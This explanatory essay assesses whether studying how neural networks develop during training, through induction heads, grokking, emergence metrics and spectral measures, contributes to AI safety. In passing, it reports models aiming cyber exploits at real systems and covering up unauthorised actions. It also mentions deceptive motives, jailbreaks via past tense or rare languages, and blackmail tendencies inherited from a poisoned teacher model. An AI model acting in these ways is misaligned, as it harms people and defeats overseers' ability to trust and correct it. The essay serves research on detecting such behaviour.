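# Does interpretability research on training dynamics contribute to AI safety? The arguments and the evidence they need

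## How structure forms inside a network during training

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, by repeatedly adjusting them to fit examples. Language models such as ChatGPT are neural networks. Their builders choose the data and the training procedure, but not what the network ends up computing. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes by examining its internals.

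Most interpretability researchers study networks that have finished training. A smaller group studies training dynamics, meaning how a network's weights, internal structure and behaviour change during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares the two approaches to anatomy and embryology, and argues that researchers who study training could catch dangerous behaviour while it is still forming.

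### Weights, loss and checkpoints

A language model receives text cut into words or word fragments, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Engineers watch the average loss over a large amount of text while a model trains.

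Gradient descent lowers the loss, starting from random weights. At each step it takes a batch of text, computes for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly (the gradient), and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In symbols, the new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the old weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the step size. The rule contains nothing about grammar or arithmetic, so any structure for them in the finished model built up over many thousands of these steps.

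A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. A researcher can test it like any other model, inspect its internals, or resume training from it under changed conditions.

Modern models go through several stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them for an open model family from the research institute Ai2. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens richer in code, mathematics and question answering, and a third stage adds another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. Fine-tuning then continues training on smaller, more specific datasets, in this case worked examples of good answers followed by pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the procedure shifts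 the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, the first three stages took about 47 days, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about nine. Most of what researchers know about how structure forms comes from studies of pretraining, or of tiny networks that learn a single task.

### Attention heads, circuits and induction heads

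Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of positions, one per token. Each position has a list of numbers that successive layers add to. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head gives every earlier position a weight based on its relevance, with the weights summing to one, and copies in a mixture of what those positions hold according to the weights.

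A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

The best-studied circuit contains an induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Given the sequence A B C A B, two heads in different layers are enough to predict C. The head in the earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position holding C now stores "preceded by B". At the final B, the induction head in the later layer compares the current token with these records. Only the position holding C matches, so the head copies from there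 and raises the probability of C.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested for induction heads by feeding models a random string of tokens twice. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and made that token a more probable output. Because the strings were random, the models could not continue them from memorised facts about which words tend to go together.

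They then followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model gained from context, they took the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of that gain arrived in one short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. By Kendiukhov's account the gain went from under 0.15 to about 0.4, in the same units as the loss. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. (Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments on whether the heads cause the gain, with firmer results for small models than for large ones.)

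### Phase transitions and grokking

Researchers call such an event a phase transition, meaning a change in structure or behaviour that is fast compared with the training around it. The term comes from physics and overstates how sudden these changes are. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so a change that looks vertical on a plot of the whole run will usually look like a slope up close. The induction window is abrupt because it takes up less than one per cent of a 300-billion-token run.

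Structure and behaviour also need not change together. The standard example is grokking, in which a model generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks that learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. The networks soon answered every training problem correctly but scored near chance on problems held back from training. Much later, with no change to the training procedure, their score on the unseen problems rose sharply. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit that does the arithmetic in such networks had been growing throughout the period when that score was flat.

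Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads each became induction-like gradually, and only their combined effect produced a sharp jump in what the model could do. They also warn that grokking experiments, unlike language-model pretraining, use small datasets and many passes over the same examples. They add that nobody has shown the quantitative results carry over to pretraining.

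### How abrupt skills add up to a smooth curve

The loss curve of a large model looks smooth even if training is full of sudden events, largely because the curve averages the loss over many tokens. Suppose a text calls for ten skills, each needed for a different share of the tokens. Before the model learns a skill, its loss on those tokens is 4.0. When it learns the skill, that loss drops to 1.0 within a thousand steps and stays there. The model learns the skills one after another, starting with the most widely used.

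| Training step | Skill just learned | Share of tokens that need it | Average loss over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 19% | 3.43 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 16% | 2.95 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 14% | 2.53 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 12% | 2.17 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10% | 1.87 |
| 6,000 | 6 | 8% | 1.63 |
| 7,000 | 7 | 7% | 1.42 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 6% | 1.24 |
| 9,000 | 9 | 5% | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3% | 1.00 |

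Plotting the last column gives a gentle curve that flattens out. Skill 6 goes from absent to complete between steps 5,000 and 6,000, but the average falls by 0.24 in that interval, slightly less than in the previous one, so the change isn't visible in the curve. With thousands of skills instead of ten, the curve would be even smoother.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They supposed that knowledge comes in discrete chunks and that models learn the most frequently used chunks first. If the frequencies follow a power law (the tenth chunk is rarer than the first by about the same factor as the hundredth is rarer than the tenth), then the total loss also falls as a power law, which is the pattern engineers observe as models and datasets grow. The frequencies they estimated from language models roughly fitted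 the prediction, though they call that result tentative. A smooth loss curve is therefore equally compatible with abrupt learning of many separate chunks and with skills that improve gradually, and telling the two apart requires finer measurements.

### The dispute over the metric

Measurement can also err the other way and show a jump where the underlying change is smooth. In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) made this argument against the then popular claim that large models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. The paper studied model size rather than training time, but the argument applies to both.

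An all-or-nothing metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task requires five digits in a row, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer earns credit. The score is then about p⁵. As p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong digits, 5(1 − p), falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems by the number of wrong tokens, and the jumps disappeared. When they used more test problems, even the small models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing metric. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

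That settled many cases, but not all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the cut-off Schaeffer and colleagues used for emergence, which required the range of scores to be 100 times the typical gap between neighbouring models. If four models scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the range would be only 8.5 times the typical gap and they would fail the test, though most people would call the last step a jump.

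More direct evidence comes from checkpoints. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, to test models throughout pretraining. It scores them by accuracy and by two continuous measures, one of which is the probability given to the correct answer. All three stay flat until the pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and then improve. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jump at the same time. This second result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because several measures of one small model are liable to move together whatever the cause.

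In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the average loss by example, and then split each example's loss by the direction in which the weights move. Every training step moves the weights along many directions at once. For each of a few dozen directions, the method estimates the change in an example's loss by multiplying the slope of that loss by the distance moved and adding a correction for curvature. Examples whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction probably depend on the same skill.

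Researchers trained a network of 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the position of the digit (units, tens and so on). None isolated the skill of carrying a one, since at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction in weight space, one group reached 97%. About 36% of the groups found this way had their breakthrough after the average loss had flattened out, while none of the groups from ordinary curves did. In a 40-million-weight model of English, the groups matched grammatical constructions, such as noun phrases that rename the noun before them.

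The carrying result is the most convincing part, because the researchers knew in advance what skill was there to find. The 36% figure deserves more caution, because their formula places a breakthrough wherever a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, so the figure shows when the groups changed fastest, but the formula sets no minimum for how abrupt the change had to be. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a jump on a task could come from one new reusable computation or from several partial ones that arrived together. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody yet knows in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. In practice, a jump in a pass-or-fail score proves little until someone has also checked a continuous score.

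### Two uses of checkpoints, and where to get them

Researchers use checkpoints for two purposes, which need different evidence. One is to explain the training history itself, such as why a mechanism arose or in what order skills appeared. For example, Chang and Bergen found in 2022 that the order in which language models acquire words depends mainly on how common the words are, whereas for children concreteness and word length also matter.

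Other researchers use a network's training history to understand the finished model. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the breakthroughs paper, argues for this approach in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. A structure in a finished network may look essential but be left over from earlier in training. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming. Switching a neuron off at the end of training can also mislead researchers about its importance, since the damage may come from its ties to the rest of the network. If a structure and an ability appear together during training, that is a further reason to connect them, though it is still only a correlation.

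The people who do this research work mostly at universities, non-profits and a few companies; Olsson and colleagues were at Anthropic. Some are part of a research programme called developmental interpretability, which Hoogland and colleagues set out in 2023. It takes much of its mathematics from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics suited to models in which many different weight settings compute the same function.

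Nearly all of these studies depend on a few open model suites. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints each. Models trained on the same version of the corpus saw the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes do not come from the data. Olmo 3 also has pretraining checkpoints, and adds the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning checkpoints that Pythia lacks. The newest suite, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), has 1,707 checkpoints across five small models. But four-fifths of their layers use a recurrent design instead of full attention, so findings about attention heads in Pythia may not transfer to them.

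Researchers can miss changes during training if a model suite saved its weights too rarely. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of early pretraining, could not use several suites for this reason. Olmo 3 has no pretraining checkpoint between the start and step 1,000, TinyLlama's first comes after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3 saved one about every 94 billion. If induction heads form in those models when they did in the ones Olsson and colleagues studied, they form before TinyLlama's and SmolLM3's first checkpoints. Even Pythia, which saved every 2.1 billion tokens by that stage, has only one checkpoint from the period when the heads would be forming.

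Outside researchers usually cannot observe how the most capable models develop during training. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies seldom share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give researchers some access to a model's internals, and that researchers even more rarely see multiple training runs of a large model. She considers this a serious gap because small accidents early in a run can affect a model in ways it does not recover from.

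## Why understanding training is said to help safety

More checkpoints would help safety only if watching a model train reveals something that examining the finished model does not. Researchers have given five reasons to expect that it does. The reasons rest on different assumptions, so an experiment that supports one is often irrelevant to the others.

### Early warning

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed organising the study of networks around phase transitions. Their modest goal was to detect when a network's internal structure changes and identify the weights involved, so that people who test models know when and where to look. Their more ambitious goal was to stop or redirect training when a dangerous capability, such as deceptiveness, starts to form.

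In the comments on that post, John Wentworth gave a stronger reason to care about transitions. A model changes slowly between transitions, so anyone watching can extrapolate and has time to react, but extrapolation fails during a transition. Suppose a lab tests a model's hacking ability once a week during training and gets 2%, 2%, 3% and then 45%. The lab could not have predicted the fourth result from the first three. If some measurement of the model's internals had begun to climb in the second week, the lab could have paused the run.

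For interpretability to give early warning of dangerous capabilities, those capabilities have to arrive in transitions. If they grow gradually, ordinary tests will reveal them in advance and interpretability will add little. An internal measurement also has to change before the behaviour does, early enough for someone to act. Hoogland and colleagues called the importance of transitions a working hypothesis and listed four ways their programme could fail. Most of the important structures might form gradually. Transitions might be so frequent that nobody could pick out the ones that matter. Each might involve most of the network, leaving researchers with as much to interpret as before. Or researchers might understand each transition separately but be unable to combine them into an account of the whole model.

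Networks can learn well even when training can move the weights in only a few directions, which is some evidence that transitions would not be too large. The worry that they would be too frequent is harder to dismiss. If Michaud and colleagues are right that a language model picks up its knowledge in a great many discrete chunks, an alarm triggered by every transition would go off almost constantly.

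The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a warning would come early enough. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether researchers could look at a network before it groks and see the algorithm it was going to learn. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the post, replied that scores on training and test data lag behind a transition, and that in a toy model a measure from singular learning theory had shown a transition under way earlier. He did not know whether it would be early enough to catch a structure as it started to form. Even a timely warning would have to distinguish dangerous structures from harmless ones, because induction heads also form in a transition and are no reason to stop training.

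### Same behaviour, different mechanism

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the same post, doubted that phase transitions should be the central focus. She thought it more important to explain how networks generalise, whether or not they learn in jumps. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on how networks generalise. It defines alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do, and starts from the fact that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in different ways.

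Suppose a customer-service model should give account details only to verified customers. In its training data, every verified customer happens to write formally and every impostor writes casually. One model trained on this data might learn to check verification, while another learns to check tone. Both would get the same score on any test drawn from the same data, but the second would give account details to an impostor who writes formally.

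Nearly all current alignment methods change what a model learns from, for example by adding examples of good answers or rewarding answers that people prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that this shapes a model's internal structure only indirectly, so developers cannot tell from good test results which structure the model has. They conclude that alignment requires understanding how data shapes structure and how structure shapes behaviour in new situations.

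They also give a reason to fear that training will favour the wrong structure. It comes from singular learning theory and applies to an idealised Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it explains the examples seen so far. Ignoring smaller terms, such a learner prefers whichever solution has the lower value of

n × L + λ × ln(n)

where n is the number of examples, L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Say a shortcut has a loss of 0.101 and a complexity of 50, while the intended solution has a loss of 0.100 and a complexity of 60. With 10,000 examples the shortcut scores about 1,471 and the intended solution 1,553, so the learner prefers the shortcut. With a million examples the intended solution wins, by 100,829 to 101,691. The preference switches at about 117,000 examples. Until then the learner favours the simpler answer even though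 the data, taken in full, point to the other one.

Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and the paper's evidence that it behaves similarly is one study of small transformers trained on regression problems. Those models first approached a simpler solution that generalised, and later a more complex, more accurate one that memorised the training problems. This supports the claim that training can pass through simple solutions on its way to complex ones, but it gives no reason to think that the simple solution will be the misaligned one.

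Developmental cognitive interpretability, a research agenda from 2026, applies similar reasoning to motives. A model may behave well in tests because it has the aims its developers intended, because it wants a high score, or because it is waiting for a chance to act differently. Researchers would model how such motives develop over a sequence of training stages and use this to predict behaviour in situations that nobody can safely test. In a first experiment, researchers trained agents to find one kind of object in a maze and then another, such as black pluses followed by red circles. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent went for. The 24 combinations of shape and colour made 276 possible pairs, but a single score for each combination was enough to capture the agents' choices. The researchers could predict those scores from the training sequence alone, including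 for sequences they had held back. They have not yet shown that the method works for language models.

These arguments make a good case that behavioural tests miss something, but it is less clear that a model's training history supplies it. Without that history, a tester who suspected the customer-service model could still send it a polite letter from an impostor, and an interpretability researcher could still examine the finished network. Chance is another difficulty. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which random variation between training runs produced separate clusters of networks that generalised differently and used different internal mechanisms. Where this happens, a researcher who knows the data and the procedure can tell which mechanisms are possible, but must examine the particular model or its own checkpoints to find out which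 one it has.

### Prevention in place of repair

Biderman and colleagues complain more broadly that AI developers train models on loosely curated data and then patch any unwanted behaviour. Film crews who run short of time on set take a similar approach when they say they will "fix it in post", meaning in post-production.

The patches often fail. Fine-tuning a model further on harmless data can undo its safety training, and users have got round that training by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts and left the model's bias as it was. Newer evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget hazardous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone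 and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Biderman and colleagues would prefer developers to predict problems from early signs, intervene during training, and eventually design procedures that avoid them. Their best example is memorisation, where a model can repeat passages of its training data word for word. If a model is on course to memorise private information, developers could change the data before it does. Partly trained checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the finished model will memorise, so a training run contains useful information about its outcome.

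But even here the knowledge is patchy. Some work finds that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training. Other work finds that memorisation peaks at the end and that models gradually forget early data unless they see it again. These results give developers no clear guidance on when to feed in sensitive documents. Researchers also can't yet predict which particular passages a large model will memorise without first training it. Biderman and colleagues tried this in 2023, judged their method insufficient, and still list the question as open.

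The failure of repair also does not show that prevention would work. On social bias, the same paper concedes that there is no known way to train an image generator to draw women in a given profession at a chosen rate. Matching that rate in the training data does not achieve it. Some prevention also requires no knowledge of training dynamics, such as excluding weapon-making instructions from the training data. Researchers need to show that studying training dynamics improves on such simple measures, for instance by identifying harmful data that nobody would have recognised by reading it.

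### Finding root causes

Companies now have a more immediate reason to want this kind of knowledge, because their models misbehave and they have to explain why. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to work out completely how models function, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could affect safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other models have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. The newest models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. The team therefore wants to understand such incidents, catch misbehaviour during training as well as in use, and anticipate how future training will affect alignment.

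Only part of that programme concerns training dynamics. Lindsey says the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers can study that in the finished model. The update is good evidence that a leading developer wants to know how training produces behaviour, but it doesn't show whether anyone can find out.

Ai2 described a more concrete case in September 2026. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the stage of Olmo's training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. This stage made the model generally more capable, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the answer labelled better encouraged compliance and the one labelled worse discouraged it. It then tested changes to the data that might reduce the problem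 without losing the gains in capability.

The company's method is meant to predict such changes before a full training run, including ones that nobody has thought to test for. For example, it showed that the training made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a change that a safety team would probably not have tested for.

Goodfire had two advantages that other investigators may lack. Ai2 publishes its data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints, and the harmful pairs were recognisable once someone looked at them. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) explain in *GhostBusters* that simple methods can work well when a behaviour is obvious in the documents, but that finding the cause is much harder when it is subtle and spread across a dataset. This can happen in distillation, where developers train a student model on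 a teacher model's answers. The student can inherit a tendency to blackmail or to censor political topics, even after the developers have removed the answers that obviously show it. Rosser and colleagues did identify an inherited trait with their own method, in a controlled test using data from a deliberately poisoned teacher.

Biderman and colleagues note that the question "which examples caused this?" can mean two things. A researcher may want to know what would happen if someone shuffled the data and trained again, or how each example affected this particular model, given the order it saw them in. The answers differ because examples seen late in training have more influence. Investigating an incident requires the second answer, but someone planning the next run needs to know what will hold when the order changes, and may not be able to learn that from an explanation of one incident.

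### Checking interpretations of finished models

Saphra argues for studying training mainly as a way to avoid mistakes. She told Quanta Magazine that people who don't understand a model's origins "don't understand why anything works". A 2009 neuroscience experiment gives reason to worry about mistakes. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

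Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that AI researchers have the same problem. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. These include sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into parts that people can label, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the answer. A random network has learned nothing, so an explanation that looks equally good before and after training cannot describe what training produced.

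Later checkpoints can expose a different mistake. Biderman and colleagues recount that single-class neurons in image classifiers had looked like a promising way to read a network before researchers traced them to early training. That warning is limited to this kind of neuron in image classifiers. Shone and Dunlap argue that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and the differences helped them find behaviours hidden in the model.

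This argument has the best evidence of the five but supports the most modest conclusion. The random-network check needs just one untrained network, and Shone and Dunlap's comparison needs two versions of a model, so neither requires following a structure as it forms. The benefit to safety is also indirect, because better interpretations make models safer only if someone would otherwise have relied on worse ones.

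### Objections

Some critics think engineering will be enough to make AI safe. Machine learning advanced mostly by trial and error, and safety might too. The best recent evidence for this view is Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The company had Claude search the literature, propose methods and data, and train models to address ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time, including deception and violations of privacy. For all ten, Claude found fixes that improved the target benchmarks without making the models less capable, and this kind of search needs no theory of how structure forms during training.

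Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer this objection with the history of the steam engine, as does Hoogland (2025) in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Tinkerers built the early engines. As later engines ran at higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, governments investigated, and engineers came to need thermodynamics. The comparison is suggestive, but flight developed differently. By Biderman and colleagues' own account, the Wright brothers made progress by measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel, well before anyone had a full theory of flight. A better reply is that benchmarks cover only the failures that someone has thought to measure. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The objection therefore holds for failures that developers can already test for, where research on training dynamics has to do better than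 an automated search with the same budget. The objection is weaker for failures that appear only after a model is in use.

Others doubt that useful theory is possible, because networks are too complicated and training too random. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes, and that developers already predict the final loss of a large run from smaller ones. But loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and averages are easier to predict than individual outcomes. Safety often depends on rare events, such as what a model does in one unusual situation. It is hard to predict which passages a model will memorise, which suggests that success with averages may not carry over to such events. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede it is "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding safety needs is out of reach.

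The complaint that safety cannot wait is about where to spend time and money. Companies are already releasing models, and filters and fine-tuning already reduce harm. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more direct problem-solving, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term measures are often necessary and want research on training to supplement them. They add that this research can be useful before any theory is complete, since even one reliable prediction helps. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the work is worthless, but it does not settle how much of a limited budget the work should get. A funder who expects very capable systems within a couple of years has reason to prefer projects with quick results. Anthropic's new priorities suggest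 that research on training can produce such results when it concerns a specific misbehaviour.

Proponents have the weakest reply to the objection that the same knowledge would make AI more capable. Samin asked whether researchers could foresee what a network would grok, and then whether that ability would also help advance capabilities. Murfet answered only the first question. Biderman and colleagues list as one benefit of their programme that a reliable prediction "saves a failed run", but a company trying to build a more powerful model cheaply would value that as much as a safety team would. A proponent could say that some results favour safety, such as a method that identifies which examples make a model deceptive, or one that makes safety testing cheaper. That is plausible for particular projects, but a general theory of how training produces abilities would be useful to everyone who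 trains models, and the case for funding it on safety grounds has to take that into account.

### The links from a measurement to a safer model

All five arguments depend on the claim that measuring a model during training will lead someone to make a better choice. For that claim to hold, several things have to be true. Suppose a lab computes a number from every checkpoint and believes that a rise in this number predicts that the model will learn to cheat its grader.

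| Link | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Valid measurement | The number tracks a mechanism inside the network. | It rises in any network when the step size changes. |
| Advance prediction | The lab fixes a threshold beforehand, and the number crosses it before the cheating starts. | The lab notices the rise only after it has seen the cheating. |
| Causation and recurrence | Disabling the mechanism reduces the cheating, and the same holds in other runs and other models. | The mechanism is a by-product, or an accident of one run. |
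| A safety-relevant property | Models that cheat in this way also do things that could hurt someone. | The cheating occurs only in toy puzzles. |
| A better decision | Acting on the warning gives a safer model than the lab would have had otherwise, at a similar cost. | A weekly behavioural test would have caught the cheating just as early. |

If any step in this argument fails, the claim that the research helps safety fails too, though the research may still be good science. For example, a measurement that perfectly predicts cheating doesn't help if the lab has no better option when it gets the warning.

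Two of the arguments need more links than they may seem to. Investigating root causes requires advance prediction even though it looks backwards, because a developer who changes the data in response to the findings is predicting that the next run will go better, and can be wrong. Checking interpretations corrects errors, and it matters for safety when those errors would have affected a decision. An example is a researcher showing that a tool gives the same explanations for a random network as for a trained one, when a lab was about to approve a model because of that tool's results.

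## Checking what a small-model measurement measures

A network that researchers have completely reverse-engineered is the easiest place to check whether a measurement tracks a mechanism. The best example is a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113.

### A circuit that adds by rotating

On a clock face with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do this kind of addition, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and holding back the rest to test it. They then worked out from its weights how it finds the answer.

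The network turns each number into five angles, one for each of its key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, the number a becomes 14a/113 of a full turn, and only the part left over after whole turns matters. For 50 that is 700/113, which leaves 22/113 of a turn, or about 70°. For 80 it leaves 103/113, or about 328°. The two angles add up to 125/113 of a turn, which leaves 12/113, or about 38°. The number 17 has the same angle, because 14 × 17 = 238, which is 12 more than 2 × 113.

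The network stores the cosines and sines of the angles rather than the angles themselves, and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here that gives 0.29 + 0.50 = 0.79, which is the cosine of 38°. The output layers then score every candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. For the right answer the difference is zero, so it scores 1, the highest possible value.

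A single frequency would leave the network open to mistakes. At frequency 14, the number 25 is only 1/113 of a turn away from 17 and scores 0.998. The other frequencies separate them:

| Frequency | Score of 17 | Score of 18 | Score of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
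| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

(The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others.)

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful noise. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas, and the loss rose by only 3%.

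### Progress measures

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could follow it through training. They defined two progress measures, numbers computed from a model's internals that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the key frequencies in the output. It is low if the circuit can do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems after removing only the key frequencies. It stays low if the network has memorised those problems and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

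For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised the training answers. From then until about epoch 9,400, its ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and test problems, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose as the circuit formed. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the next phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, these networks did not grok.

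These two measures are about as valid as a measurement of a network can be, because each directly tests a circuit that the researchers had already confirmed. But the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to keep or delete, and another run can settle on different ones. Barez and colleagues describe it as typical for researchers to derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues said that they could not predict when a network would grok.

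That limit is easy to leave out when describing the result. The Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, tells students on a course page that tracking the circuit "could predict grokking 2000 epochs early". The measures had changed by then in the experiment, but someone could see this only after finding the circuit at the end of training.

The method also takes a lot of manual work and applies to one task. Nobody has a comparable description of the circuit for deceiving a user, for example, so researchers can't write down a restricted loss for it. They have therefore looked for measurements that don't require knowing the circuit.

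### Spectral measures

A spectral measure is computed from the singular values or eigenvalues of weights, weight updates or activations. The version in Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, uses weight updates and takes four steps:

1. Save the weights at regular intervals and subtract each copy from the next. Each difference is a list with one number per weight.
2. Stack the most recent differences, typically ten, as the rows of a matrix.
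3. Compute the matrix's singular values. Each one belongs to a direction in which the weights can move, and measures how much the stacked updates moved that way. List them from largest to smallest.
4. Divide each singular value by the next one and find the largest ratio.

Suppose the singular values are 10, 8, 1.2 and 1.0. The ratios between consecutive values are 10/8 = 1.25, 8/1.2 = 6.67 and 1.2/1.0 = 1.2. The largest ratio is between the second and third values, so the method treats the first two directions as consistent movement and the other two as noise. Xu calls the boundary between them the spectral edge. It was much less distinct in the two language models Xu studied, where the ratio peaked at about 1.75 and 1.13.

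Spectral entropy uses the whole list of values instead of one gap. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, compute it from activations. They run 512 training problems through the model and record the activations just before the output layer. They then calculate the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which measure how much the activations vary in each direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives a share p, and the entropy is

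H = −Σ p ln(p) / ln(d)

where d is the number of directions. If the activations vary equally in every direction, H is 1. If all the variation lies in one direction, H is 0. Using the same four numbers as eigenvalues, the shares are 49.5%, 39.6%, 5.9% and 5.0%. The sum comes to 1.03, and dividing by ln(4) = 1.39 gives an entropy of 0.74. A falling entropy means that the activations are concentrating in fewer directions.

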